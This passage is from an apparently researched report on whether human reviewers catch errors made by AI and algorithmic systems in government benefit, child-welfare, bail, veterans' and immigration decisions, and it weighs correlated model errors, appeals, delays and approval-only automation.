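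Wrong suggestions also made caseworkers less accurate. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions, mostly hard ones, for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% of these right. Those who saw a correct suggestion got 73% right, and those who saw a wrong one got 18.5%. The drop was largest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

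Caseworkers ended up with the right answer after 18.5% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions, and with a wrong answer after 27% of its correct ones. By the formula, the chatbot would have to get more than about 59% of these questions wrong before the caseworkers improved on it. On the easy questions this threshold is about 33%, though there were only four of them.

The caseworkers apparently couldn't tell how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions regardless of how accurate it was. They spent about 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without, which left little time for checking. More experienced caseworkers did hardly any better.

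A real reviewer might do better than the caseworkers in this study. The researchers asked them not to use Google or other outside tools, whereas an official can open the policy manual. About 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check, although the results were similar for those who passed. The caseworkers also advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. Government officials who decide food stamp cases all day should know the rules better.

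In other ways the test was easier than real work. The caseworkers didn't have to decide what to ask the chatbot, and experts had chosen the suggestions for quality. A real chatbot that some Los Angeles caseworkers use answered 85% of a set of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers left out the answer options. Caseworkers also have more to check when an answer is long and partly irrelevant than when it only names an option.

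### Adjudicators who improved the AI's work

In the Colorado unemployment trial, people did improve on the AI's drafts. The eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the model, and wrote 788 sets of follow-up questions for old claims. When they had the model's draft, they left it unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never threw it away. In 202 blind comparisons, the agency's quality reviewers strongly preferred the edited questions to the model's raw drafts.

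But the adjudicators did just as well without the model. In 750 comparisons, the quality reviewers had no clear preference between questions written with its help and without it. The model saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought it.

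The model's unedited drafts did better than the agency's original questions but worse than the ones unaided adjudicators wrote. Magesh and colleagues write that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator working under ideal conditions, which overstates the result of their own comparison.

The model did seem to help the two adjudicators whose unaided questions the quality reviewers had liked least. With the model, the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared. Two people are too few to prove much, but an agency that has just hired dozens of beginners during a recession might gain more from such a tool than the average result suggests.

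Several differences could explain why human review worked better in Colorado than in Los Angeles. The adjudicators were better at the task than this small model, and they could read the whole claim. They could also improve a draft by deleting a useless question or adding a missing one, while a caseworker facing a multiple-choice question could only accept or reject the answer. Because the adjudicators were editing drafts, the trial is weak evidence about how well people review determinations. Nobody measured whether an adjudicator would notice that a model had wrongly refused a claim.

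### Who is better alone

Experiments in other fields suggest that the relative skill of the person and the machine matters a great deal. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which researchers measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an official reviewing a government system would.

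On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

One study in the collection shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, reviewers help most when they are better at the task than the AI, which is when an agency has the least reason to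 use it.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as in a yes-or-no determination. When people wrote or designed something, the combinations did slightly better on average, though the gain could have been due to chance. The Colorado adjudicators were writing, which is another reason not to expect the same benefit when officials approve refusals.

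These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain against the better of people alone or AI alone, which hinted at a change. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found the earlier pattern again. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two.

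The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so an agency can't use either average to predict how its own reviewers will do. It still has reason not to assume that a person working with an AI will do better than the AI alone.

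People can sometimes outperform a stronger AI when they work with it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, the people were right 55.5% of the time and the language model GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. People who could chat with the model did better than either. They improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself.

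Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people who had no advice. An official who receives a finished recommendation and a box to tick is in much the same position. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the contrast. Still, an agency could cheaply let its reviewers question a model about a draft, then test whether they catch more mistakes.

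### When officials resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare natural test of whether real officials catch a system's errors. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which families to investigate after reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. For some time, the program misread some of those records, for example by counting zero where there was a history, and displayed the wrong score.

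In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff did. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The staff seem to have been right to investigate more of the families with scores that were too low, because investigators who visited opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others.

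Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The program flagged the highest-risk families for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to ignore the flag. They ignored 43% of the flags that the program had raised by mistake, but also about a third of all flags. That is some ability to tell them apart, though not a lot. (Ignoring a correct flag wasn't always a mistake either, because the score measured only one part of what staff had to consider.)

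De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the original call and could open the family's records, where they could find history missing from the program's inputs. The staff had also learned the job before the score existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. An agency that relies on experienced reviewers today may run short of them in ten years if new staff only check a machine's work.

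The officials who suspended British child benefit over flight records had no such second view of the case.

However, reviewers can make worse decisions than the algorithm even when they have extra information. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The judges have information that the algorithm lacks, such as the defendant's mental health and finances. Yet their overrides increased the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same number of people.

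About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. Many of the weaker judges overreacted to unrelated events, detaining more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The other 10% beat the algorithm and reported paying more attention to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race.

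These estimates involve some guesswork, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues worked around this by comparing strict and lenient judges, whom the court assigned to cases more or less at random. They got similar results with several methods. A few reviewers can apparently be very good even when the average reviewer is not. An agency could track whose overrides turn out to be right and assign the reviewing to those people.

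### Two trials in child protection

Randomised trials give better evidence on whether scores help officials, though not on whether officials correct the scores. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 children in an American county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could look up a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care. Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% among the children whose score was available, although the teams didn't investigate more families.

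The teams got better at choosing which high-scoring families to investigate, but they were no more likely to investigate such families than before, so they weren't simply following the score. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on recent changes. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

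The law didn't allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated it with assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Children did better when teams had the score than in this simulation, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people and the algorithm together probably outperformed the algorithm alone. Their evidence is firmer on fairness than on children's health, because the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income families.

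A trial in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, also had good results (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and fewer of the children were later the subject of new reports. The trial compared supervisors with and without the score, so it shows the effect of giving them the score but not whether the supervisors improved on the score alone.

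In both trials the score summed up only the past, while the officials also considered the new allegation and whether a visit would do any good. A language model that reads the whole file and drafts a refusal covers much more of the decision, so the official has less to add unless they can find out something that isn't in the file.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may follow bad advice, for example by signing a mistaken refusal, or may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The second error is harder for an agency to discover, because a claim with a problem the system missed looks just like a claim with nothing wrong.

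Reviewers miss errors partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a better opinion of AI. Nevada's appeals tool creates the same problem, because disagreeing takes a referee more work than signing.

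Time pressure and complicated tasks make the problem worse, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. An agency usually introduces AI to save time, but a reviewer who rereads the file, checks the wage records and thinks about the law needs nearly as long as an official who decides the case from scratch. If the agency expects to save a lot of time, it is counting on the reviewer to skip most of that work. A serious check would be hard to do in the five minutes that Nevada hopes each ruling will take.

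Reviewers may also defer because an official who overrules a model and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with. The Kentucky bail judges described earlier may have deferred for this reason. (Albright puts the effect of a lenient recommendation there at 30–40%, rather than the 50% that Ozer and colleagues cite.)

Some of the laboratory evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found the bias with studies that didn't. Many of those that found it had paid online workers to do tasks they knew and cared little about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much less of it, or none. The Los Angeles caseworkers are a partial exception, because wrong suggestions misled them badly even though they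 were professionals answering questions about a programme they work with.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. The public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Training that only teaches officials to be suspicious could therefore increase errors, particularly if the software is usually right.

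### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking the AI to explain itself is the most popular remedy, and the results are mixed. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence ratings significantly changed how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. That could just mean that people follow advice more readily when it comes with reasons, which helps if the advice is good. The people who did worse on every question the AI got wrong had also been given explanations.

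According to research that Gosciak and colleagues cite, there is little evidence that warning people about a chatbot's mistakes helps, and the warnings may also put people off correct answers. The researchers are more hopeful about quoting the exact policy text next to each suggestion, so that a caseworker can check it. Earlier research found that people trust answers with citations more, but the team is still testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. For a benefits decision, the caseworker would also need to see the payslip or the employer's statement.

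De-Arteaga and colleagues note that holding reviewers accountable has reduced automation bias in some experiments. In an agency, the effect would depend a lot on what reviewers were accountable for. Reviewers will learn to approve the system's decisions if managers question only the overrides. If managers instead check a random sample of all decisions, an official who signs a bad refusal is as likely to be caught as one who wrongly overturns a good one.

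Dividing the work looks more promising than having a person check all of it. In the update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task. In a benefits office, for example, software could add up the wages while an official interviewed the worker about why she quit. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers didn't set out to test this, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review found only three experiments of this kind.

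Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that agencies using AI to detect fraud should examine how their staff use its scores as well as whether the scores are accurate. An agency can test whether its own reviewers help by slipping closed cases with known answers into their normal queue, some with a correct output and some with a deliberately wrong one. The share of wrong outputs the reviewers correct is *c*, and the share of correct outputs they overturn is *w*.

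Most of the planted cases should have correct outputs. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch half of its mistakes, they reduce total errors if they wrongly change 0.5% of the correct outputs, but increase them if they wrongly change 2%. The agency needs roughly a thousand correct outputs to tell those two rates apart with any confidence. It should also add the incorrect outputs gradually, over several months, because reviewers who suddenly find a mistake in every fifth case will look for mistakes much harder than they normally do.

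## What an error rate leaves out: scale, detection, appeals and delay

An agency can test its officials, software and reviewers on the same cases and choose the arrangement that makes the fewest mistakes, but two arrangements with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Wrongly refusing 1,000 people does much less harm if nearly all of them win on appeal within a month than if none of them ever appeal.

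### A bad year

When one adjudicator misreads a payslip, the adjudicator at the next desk doesn't usually make the same mistake that day, but a faulty line in a program affects every case that runs through it. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much this can matter.

An agency makes a million determinations a year. Its officials get 10% of them wrong, independently of one another, which comes to about 100,000 errors every year. Software would normally get 2% wrong, or 20,000. But each year there is a 3% chance of a fault, such as a botched update, that spoils 60% of the software's determinations. In such a year, the software would make 608,000 errors: 600,000 from the fault and 8,000 (2%) among the other 400,000 cases. Its average is

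$$0.97 \times 20{,}000 + 0.03 \times 608{,}000 = 37{,}640$$

A risk-neutral agency, which cares only about the average, would choose the software. A risk-averse agency might not. Suppose it measures harm by the square of the number of errors, so that a year with twice as many errors counts as four times as bad. The officials' score is 100,000², or 1.00 in units of ten billion. The software's average score is

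$$0.97 \times 20{,}000^2 + 0.03 \times 608{,}000^2 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{10}$$

By this measure, the agency should keep its officials.

| | Errors in a normal year | Errors in a bad year | Average errors | Average squared errors (ten billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Officials** | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| **Software, fault lasts all year** | 20,000 | 608,000 | 37,640 | 1.15 |
| **Software, fault lasts a month** | 20,000 | 69,000 | 21,470 | 0.05 |

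Squaring the errors may seem odd, because a family that loses its benefit is no worse off if 600,000 others lose theirs too. A claimant who knew only these numbers would prefer the software, which has a 3.8% chance of wronging them, compared with the officials' 10%. The best reason for squaring is that a flood of errors can overwhelm whatever is supposed to correct them. If 7% of the wronged people appealed, the officials' errors would lead to 7,000 appeals a year, but the software's bad year would lead to nearly 43,000. A tribunal that could hear 10,000 a year would need more than four years to get through them. (A manager who wants to avoid blame may dread the bad year even more, but that isn't a harm to claimants.)

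However, the case for the officials depends on a small difference in the chance of a fault. If the yearly chance were 2.5% instead of 3%, the software would be the better choice even with squared errors, and no agency could estimate the chance of a rare fault that precisely.

The agency has more control over how long a fault lasts. If monitoring stops it after a month, the fault causes 50,000 wrong determinations, bringing the total for the bad year to 69,000. The software then does better on both counts. Even in its bad year, it would make fewer errors than the officials do in a normal one, as long as the agency stopped the fault within about seven weeks.

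The example makes the officials look better than real ones, who share training, manuals and instructions that can lead them to make the same kind of mistake, as the British staff did when they stopped child benefit because of flight records. It also makes the software look better by assuming that the agency can stop using it. An agency that has dismissed its adjudicators may have to either keep issuing faulty decisions or stop issuing decisions altogether.

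### How faults come to light

A shared fault can be easier to find than scattered human errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to trace to one algorithm than to many interacting ones. A shared fault is also easier to correct. Once programmers have fixed a wage rule, the agency can rerun its old cases and find everyone the rule harmed, including people who never complained. By contrast, if an adjudicator has misunderstood "good cause" for three years, someone has to find the files and decide each case again.

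Human errors can stay hidden even when an agency looks for them. The American Board of Veterans' Appeals reported that 94% of its 2018 decisions were free of legal errors, based on a random sample that its own attorneys checked. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the law professors Daniel Ho and David Marcus report that when veterans appealed decisions that the Board's attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back three quarters of them.

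Like other reversal rates, this one covers only decisions that people appealed. The court also applied a stricter standard than the board's attorneys. It often sent cases back because the board had explained its findings badly, according to GAO testimony to Congress (Curda 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*), whereas the attorneys look only for errors they consider "undebatable". Still, Ho and Marcus found that courts were just as likely to reverse decisions the attorneys had checked as those they hadn't, so the checks apparently did little good.

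Curda also reports that the board hadn't fully analysed the causes of its most common errors or checked whether its judges shared misunderstandings of the law. The board disagreed with GAO's recommendation to study the judges' consistency. Officials at an agency like this could share a large fault without the agency knowing.

But people can also overlook or ignore a shared software fault. MiDAS accused people by itself for almost two years, and Robodebt, which affected hundreds of thousands of people, continued for years after government lawyers had questioned its method. Ordinary administrative faults can last a long time too. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found 10,541 claims that the department had never passed on to its regional offices, including 7,782 that had been waiting for at least six months (VA OIG, 2024). More than 99% needed specialist teams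 that mostly handle herbicide-related claims, so the fault repeatedly affected the same kind of veteran. A weekly list of the oldest unassigned claims would probably have revealed it.

In the invented example, the agency could easily notice the fault within a month. If experts rechecked 50 random determinations a week, they would normally find about one error, but during the fault they would find about 30. A fault that affected one claimant in a thousand would be much harder to notice, because the sample would include one of those claimants only about every 20 weeks. To find such a fault, the agency would need to look at small groups separately and take their complaints seriously.

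### One model in many offices

Errors can also be correlated across agencies. In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford to build their own automated systems, and that American federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service for hiring. Researchers call this sharing "algorithmic monoculture" and worry that it will lead every organisation to refuse the same people.

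Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to unemployment pay, food stamps and housing aid, and each programme wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, about 14,300 people lose at least one benefit, but only 12 or 13 lose all three. If the programmes all refuse the same people because they share a model, 5,000 people lose all three benefits and the rest lose none. There are 15,000 wrongful refusals either way, but a household can often survive the loss of one benefit if it still has the other two.

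Some evidence suggests that sharing has this effect. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems give bad results to the same people more often. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

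Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't increase the number of people without jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left out, however many algorithms the firms use. This is a good answer for hiring but a much weaker one for benefits, because an agency is supposed to pay everyone who meets a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds a person is more likely to succeed somewhere if the algorithms differ.

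Another argument against monoculture is also mainly about competition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when several organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. The argument suits firms that choose from the same pool of candidates, since a second firm gains from judging the remaining candidates independently. It applies less to government agencies, because a food stamp office doesn't choose from the people an unemployment agency passed over.

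Buying models from different companies may help less than agencies expect. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because nearly every sensible forecaster is wrong when something unlikely happens.

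These correlations make a second model a weak check on the first. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

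According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), estimates of excess agreement between models can almost vanish if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. A misleading question, for example, may lead even unrelated models to the same wrong answer, so not every shared error should be blamed on similar training. But an agency that uses one model to check another will still miss the errors they share, whatever the cause.

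An agency that uses AI to mark its AI's answers may also get a score that is too high. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because the judges marked as correct the mistakes they would have made themselves. People should therefore mark at least a sample of the answers.

### Who appeals

Appeals can correct wrongful denials only if people file them. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 entitled claimants, half of those people appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. That leaves 60 people without their benefit. If software wrongly refuses only 70 people but just 10% of them appeal, with the same success rate, about 64 are left without it, even though the software makes fewer mistakes.

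Agencies rarely know what share of their wrong decisions are appealed. They can count refusals and appeals, but they don't know how many of the people who didn't appeal had a good case. The British disability figure of 7% is a share of all initial decisions, including correct ones.

Data on people who don't appeal is rare, but Michigan reviewed unappealed fraud penalties and reversed roughly 44,000 of them. This shows that tens of thousands of mistaken fraud findings can go unappealed. The share of wronged people who appealed can't be calculated from this review, because the number who did appeal is missing.

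People are much more likely to keep appealing in some programmes. When the US Social Security Administration refuses someone a disability benefit, that person can usually ask a second examiner to reconsider the case, then go to a judge, then to an Appeals Council and finally to court. According to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020), about 77% of the people refused at reconsideration asked for a hearing. Only 35% of those who lost at the hearing went to the Appeals Council, and only 3.1% of those who lost within the agency went to court.

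These percentages don't include people who gave up after the initial refusal, and they cover correct refusals as well as wrong ones. Of the applicants whose appeals had ended, 49% eventually got benefits. If even a quarter of the people who stopped at reconsideration would have won on appeal, about 58 of every 1,000 people refused at that stage lost a benefit by stopping.

Appealing doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at the case, either. In the VA's old appeals system, software automatically closed an appeal if staff hadn't entered the date the veteran's form arrived. The department's inspector general estimated that the software had wrongly closed about 2,300 appeals in the last three months of 2015. The department counted them as resolved and didn't tell the veterans.

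### Small mistakes and ruinous ones

Many error rates, like the 44% figure for food stamps, count both faulty notices and wrong decisions. VA investigators examined cases in which the department proposed or completed a cut to a veteran's compensation, and estimated that staff had made at least one error in about 34% of them. According to the American Legion Department of California, these errors ranged from incomplete notices to incorrect dates for the change in payments.

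The Board of Veterans' Appeals separates its errors into customer service errors, procedural errors, and mistakes of fact or law that clearly changed the result. An agency comparing officials with software could also record how much money each error cost the person and how long the loss lasted. A model that made half as many mistakes as officials would be a poor replacement if its mistakes were typically ten times as expensive.

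The distribution of harm can also change while accuracy stays the same. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show this for systems that rank people for scarce help. Suppose two groups of 100 people need housing, and the 50 people with the highest risk scores include 45 from the first group and five from the second. With 125 homes, the agency can house those 50 people and half of the rest, which is about 73% of the first group and 53% of the second. With only 50 homes, it can house 45% of the first group and 5% of the second. The share housed in the first group goes from 1.4 times the share in the second to nine times, although the scores haven't changed and may all be correct.

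### What waiting costs

A person entitled to benefits who waits eight months for a decision goes without the money for eight months, but the wait doesn't count in the error rate if the agency eventually approves the claim. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, the Social Security Administration typically took 110 to 120 days to decide an initial disability claim in the late 2010s, and an average of 230 days in the first eight months of the 2024 fiscal year. People who appeal wait another seven months, according to agency figures cited by Gailmard, Ho and Krass (2025). One man in AARP's report had eight operations and had to live on public assistance during the five years before the agency approved his claim.

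GAO found that 109,725 people died while waiting for the result of a disability appeal from 2008 to 2019, about 1.2% of those who appealed. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people went bankrupt while waiting. GAO didn't examine whether the delay caused any of these deaths or bankruptcies. Many of these people were seriously ill, and another 45,000 had gone bankrupt before they applied, so money troubles often came first. But the government eventually approved 44.6% of the people who went bankrupt while waiting, so about 21,000 people went bankrupt waiting for a benefit that they were later granted.

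The VA inspector general's *Review of Timeliness of the Appeals Process* (2018) estimated that about 1,600 (7%) of the 23,200 appeals that the VA's benefits staff counted as resolved in one quarter had closed because the veteran or other appellant died. About 1,100 of those who died had been waiting for more than a year. The 7% is a share of the appeals closed in that quarter, though Magesh and colleagues describe it as the share of injured veterans who die while waiting. The inspector general couldn't tell how many of the people who died would have won.

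An agency can compare delay with error by counting the months that entitled people go without their benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 entitled people apply. Officials take eight months and wrongly refuse 50 of them, while software takes one month and wrongly refuses 100. If everyone wrongly refused wins an appeal after another 15 months, people go without their benefit for a total of 8,750 months under the officials and 2,500 under the software. By this measure, the software does much less harm even though it makes twice as many errors.

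Now suppose that nobody appeals and everyone wrongly refused loses ten years of benefits. The totals become 14,000 months for the officials and 13,000 for the software, so the software's speed barely makes up for its mistakes. A fast, less accurate system is much easier to defend if people can get its mistakes corrected.

The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* argues that inaction is also a risk and warns of "analysis paralysis", in which fear of getting AI wrong holds up even low-risk projects. But the chapter gives little evidence of how much harm inaction does. It relies partly on a 2014 Stanford document that attributed unnecessary deaths to the slow adoption of AI but did not measure what a government would gain by moving faster. Figures like GAO's show that waiting is harmful, but an agency still has to show that its AI would shorten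 the wait, and the Colorado tool saved adjudicators almost no time.

### Would more staff do as well?

Agencies can also reduce delays by hiring people. In 2025, when callers were facing long waits, Canada's tax agency kept or rehired staff and then answered a much larger share of its calls. In the veterans' appeals that the VA OIG examined, a single period of inactivity took up an average of 45% to 76% of the processing time, depending on the stage. One veteran asked in October 2014 for his appeal to go to the board, and staff took 402 days to certify it because managers had put them on new claims, knowing that appeals would suffer.

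When the department reorganised its appeals work and gave it more resources, output rose by 24% in a year. So the objection is a good one, and an agency that wants to use AI to cut its backlog should compare that with spending the same money on staff. It should also look for delays it could fix without either. In one case, the department took more than a year to carry out a board decision in a veteran's favour.

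However, moving staff between queues may only move the delay, and getting the same people to work faster can reduce quality. The Board of Veterans' Appeals increased its decisions by 62% in one year, from 52,661 to 85,288, under higher quotas. One judge told Ho and Marcus, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, describes years of attempts by agencies to manage this trade-off between quantity and quality. This is a reason to hire enough people rather than raise quotas.

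Hiring more staff needs funding every year. The VA's inspector general criticised the shortage of appeals staff in 2012, when about 255,000 appeals were pending, and by 2015 the number had risen to about 319,000. The department then decided it needed more people, and GAO questioned whether it had planned and tested its wider reforms well enough, according to FedSmith (2017). If nobody will fund more adjudicators, comparing AI with a fully staffed agency makes AI look worse than it should, because claimants' actual alternative is an understaffed one.

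Sudden surges in claims are the hardest problem to solve by hiring. Magesh and colleagues report that the share of American unemployment payments arriving on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. States could hardly have trained enough adjudicators in a few weeks, whereas software that already worked could have handled many more cases. But Congress also created new unemployment programmes then, with rules that no existing software had been tested on. An agency relying on software would therefore have faced its greatest risk of a shared fault when the most people needed money.

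## Ways to deploy AI without reviewing every case

Agencies have many options between approving every output by hand and checking nothing. Some limit what software may decide alone, and others help staff find a fault before it hurts many people. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has used several of these options since 2018, and its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

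IRCC's tools follow if-then rules, some written by officers and others derived by machine learning from past decisions. The department doesn't let staff use generative AI such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). An agency could use a language model in the same arrangements, but Canada's results wouldn't show how often the model would be wrong.

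### Software that can approve but not refuse

With approval-only automation, software may approve an application, but only an official may refuse one. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that the department's tools never refuse applications or recommend refusals.

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how Canada sorts visitor visa applications. Officers' rules first pick out applications that need a person, such as one for a child travelling alone. A statistical model then sorts the rest into three tiers. It approves the eligibility of people in the simplest tier, such as returning visitors with a good travel history, and officers assess eligibility for everyone else. An officer also checks every applicant for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. Most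 visa-exempt travellers need an electronic travel authorization before they fly to Canada, and according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, the system grants some of these applications by itself.

In the first pilot, with online applications from China, 40% fell into the simplest tier. The average time to process one of them dropped from 6 minutes 48 seconds to 52 seconds (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019, *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*). That saves about 40 hours of work for every 1,000 applications received.

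Software that can only approve applications can't wrongly refuse anyone, but it can approve people who don't qualify. In a benefits agency, that mistake can hurt the claimant too, if the agency notices a year later and wants the money back. Approval-only automation therefore protects claimants much better if the agency writes off debts that its own software caused.

People the software doesn't approve may also wait longer. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined a similar tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner was sponsoring them. Applications the tool approved for eligibility took an average of 7.7 months, compared with 9.5 for those that officers assessed. The tool sent nearly all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. IRCC had planned to move staff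 to the harder cases to keep waiting times roughly equal, but it didn't move enough of them or check whether the tool was shortening everyone's wait.

IRCC replied in *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) that the tool puts no application on hold, and that the cases officers handle often need extra work, such as checking unfamiliar foreign documents or the custody of a child. This extra work probably explains part of the gap. The audit also didn't compare these waits with those of similar applicants before the tool existed. But officers complete a fixed number of permanent residence applications each year to meet admission targets. If easy cases are ready sooner, they can fill more of those places, leaving harder cases for the following year. The Auditor General of Canada found that the department knew the harder cases were being left behind.

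Officers may also become more suspicious of the applications they receive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants should be refused, and the software correctly approves 400 of the others. Officers used to refuse one applicant in ten, but they should now refuse one in six of the 600 who remain. An officer who gets used to this, or who knows that the software did not approve a file, may start looking for reasons to refuse. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a page by the immigration law firm Meurrens Law, raises this worry about officers who know a file's tier.

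According to the impact assessment examined in *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), IRCC tries to prevent this by not showing officers the sorting rules or the system's analysis. It also trains them not to refuse a file just because the tool didn't approve it. Neither measure changes the mix of cases officers see. The department could test for priming by giving some officers a random mix of all applications and comparing their decisions on hard cases with other officers' decisions on similar ones.

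Requiring a person to make every refusal also does little if someone profits from refusals. In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies, which may use AI, decide in advance whether to approve certain procedures, and a clinician must review every denial. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that by March the government had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. The companies can earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim.

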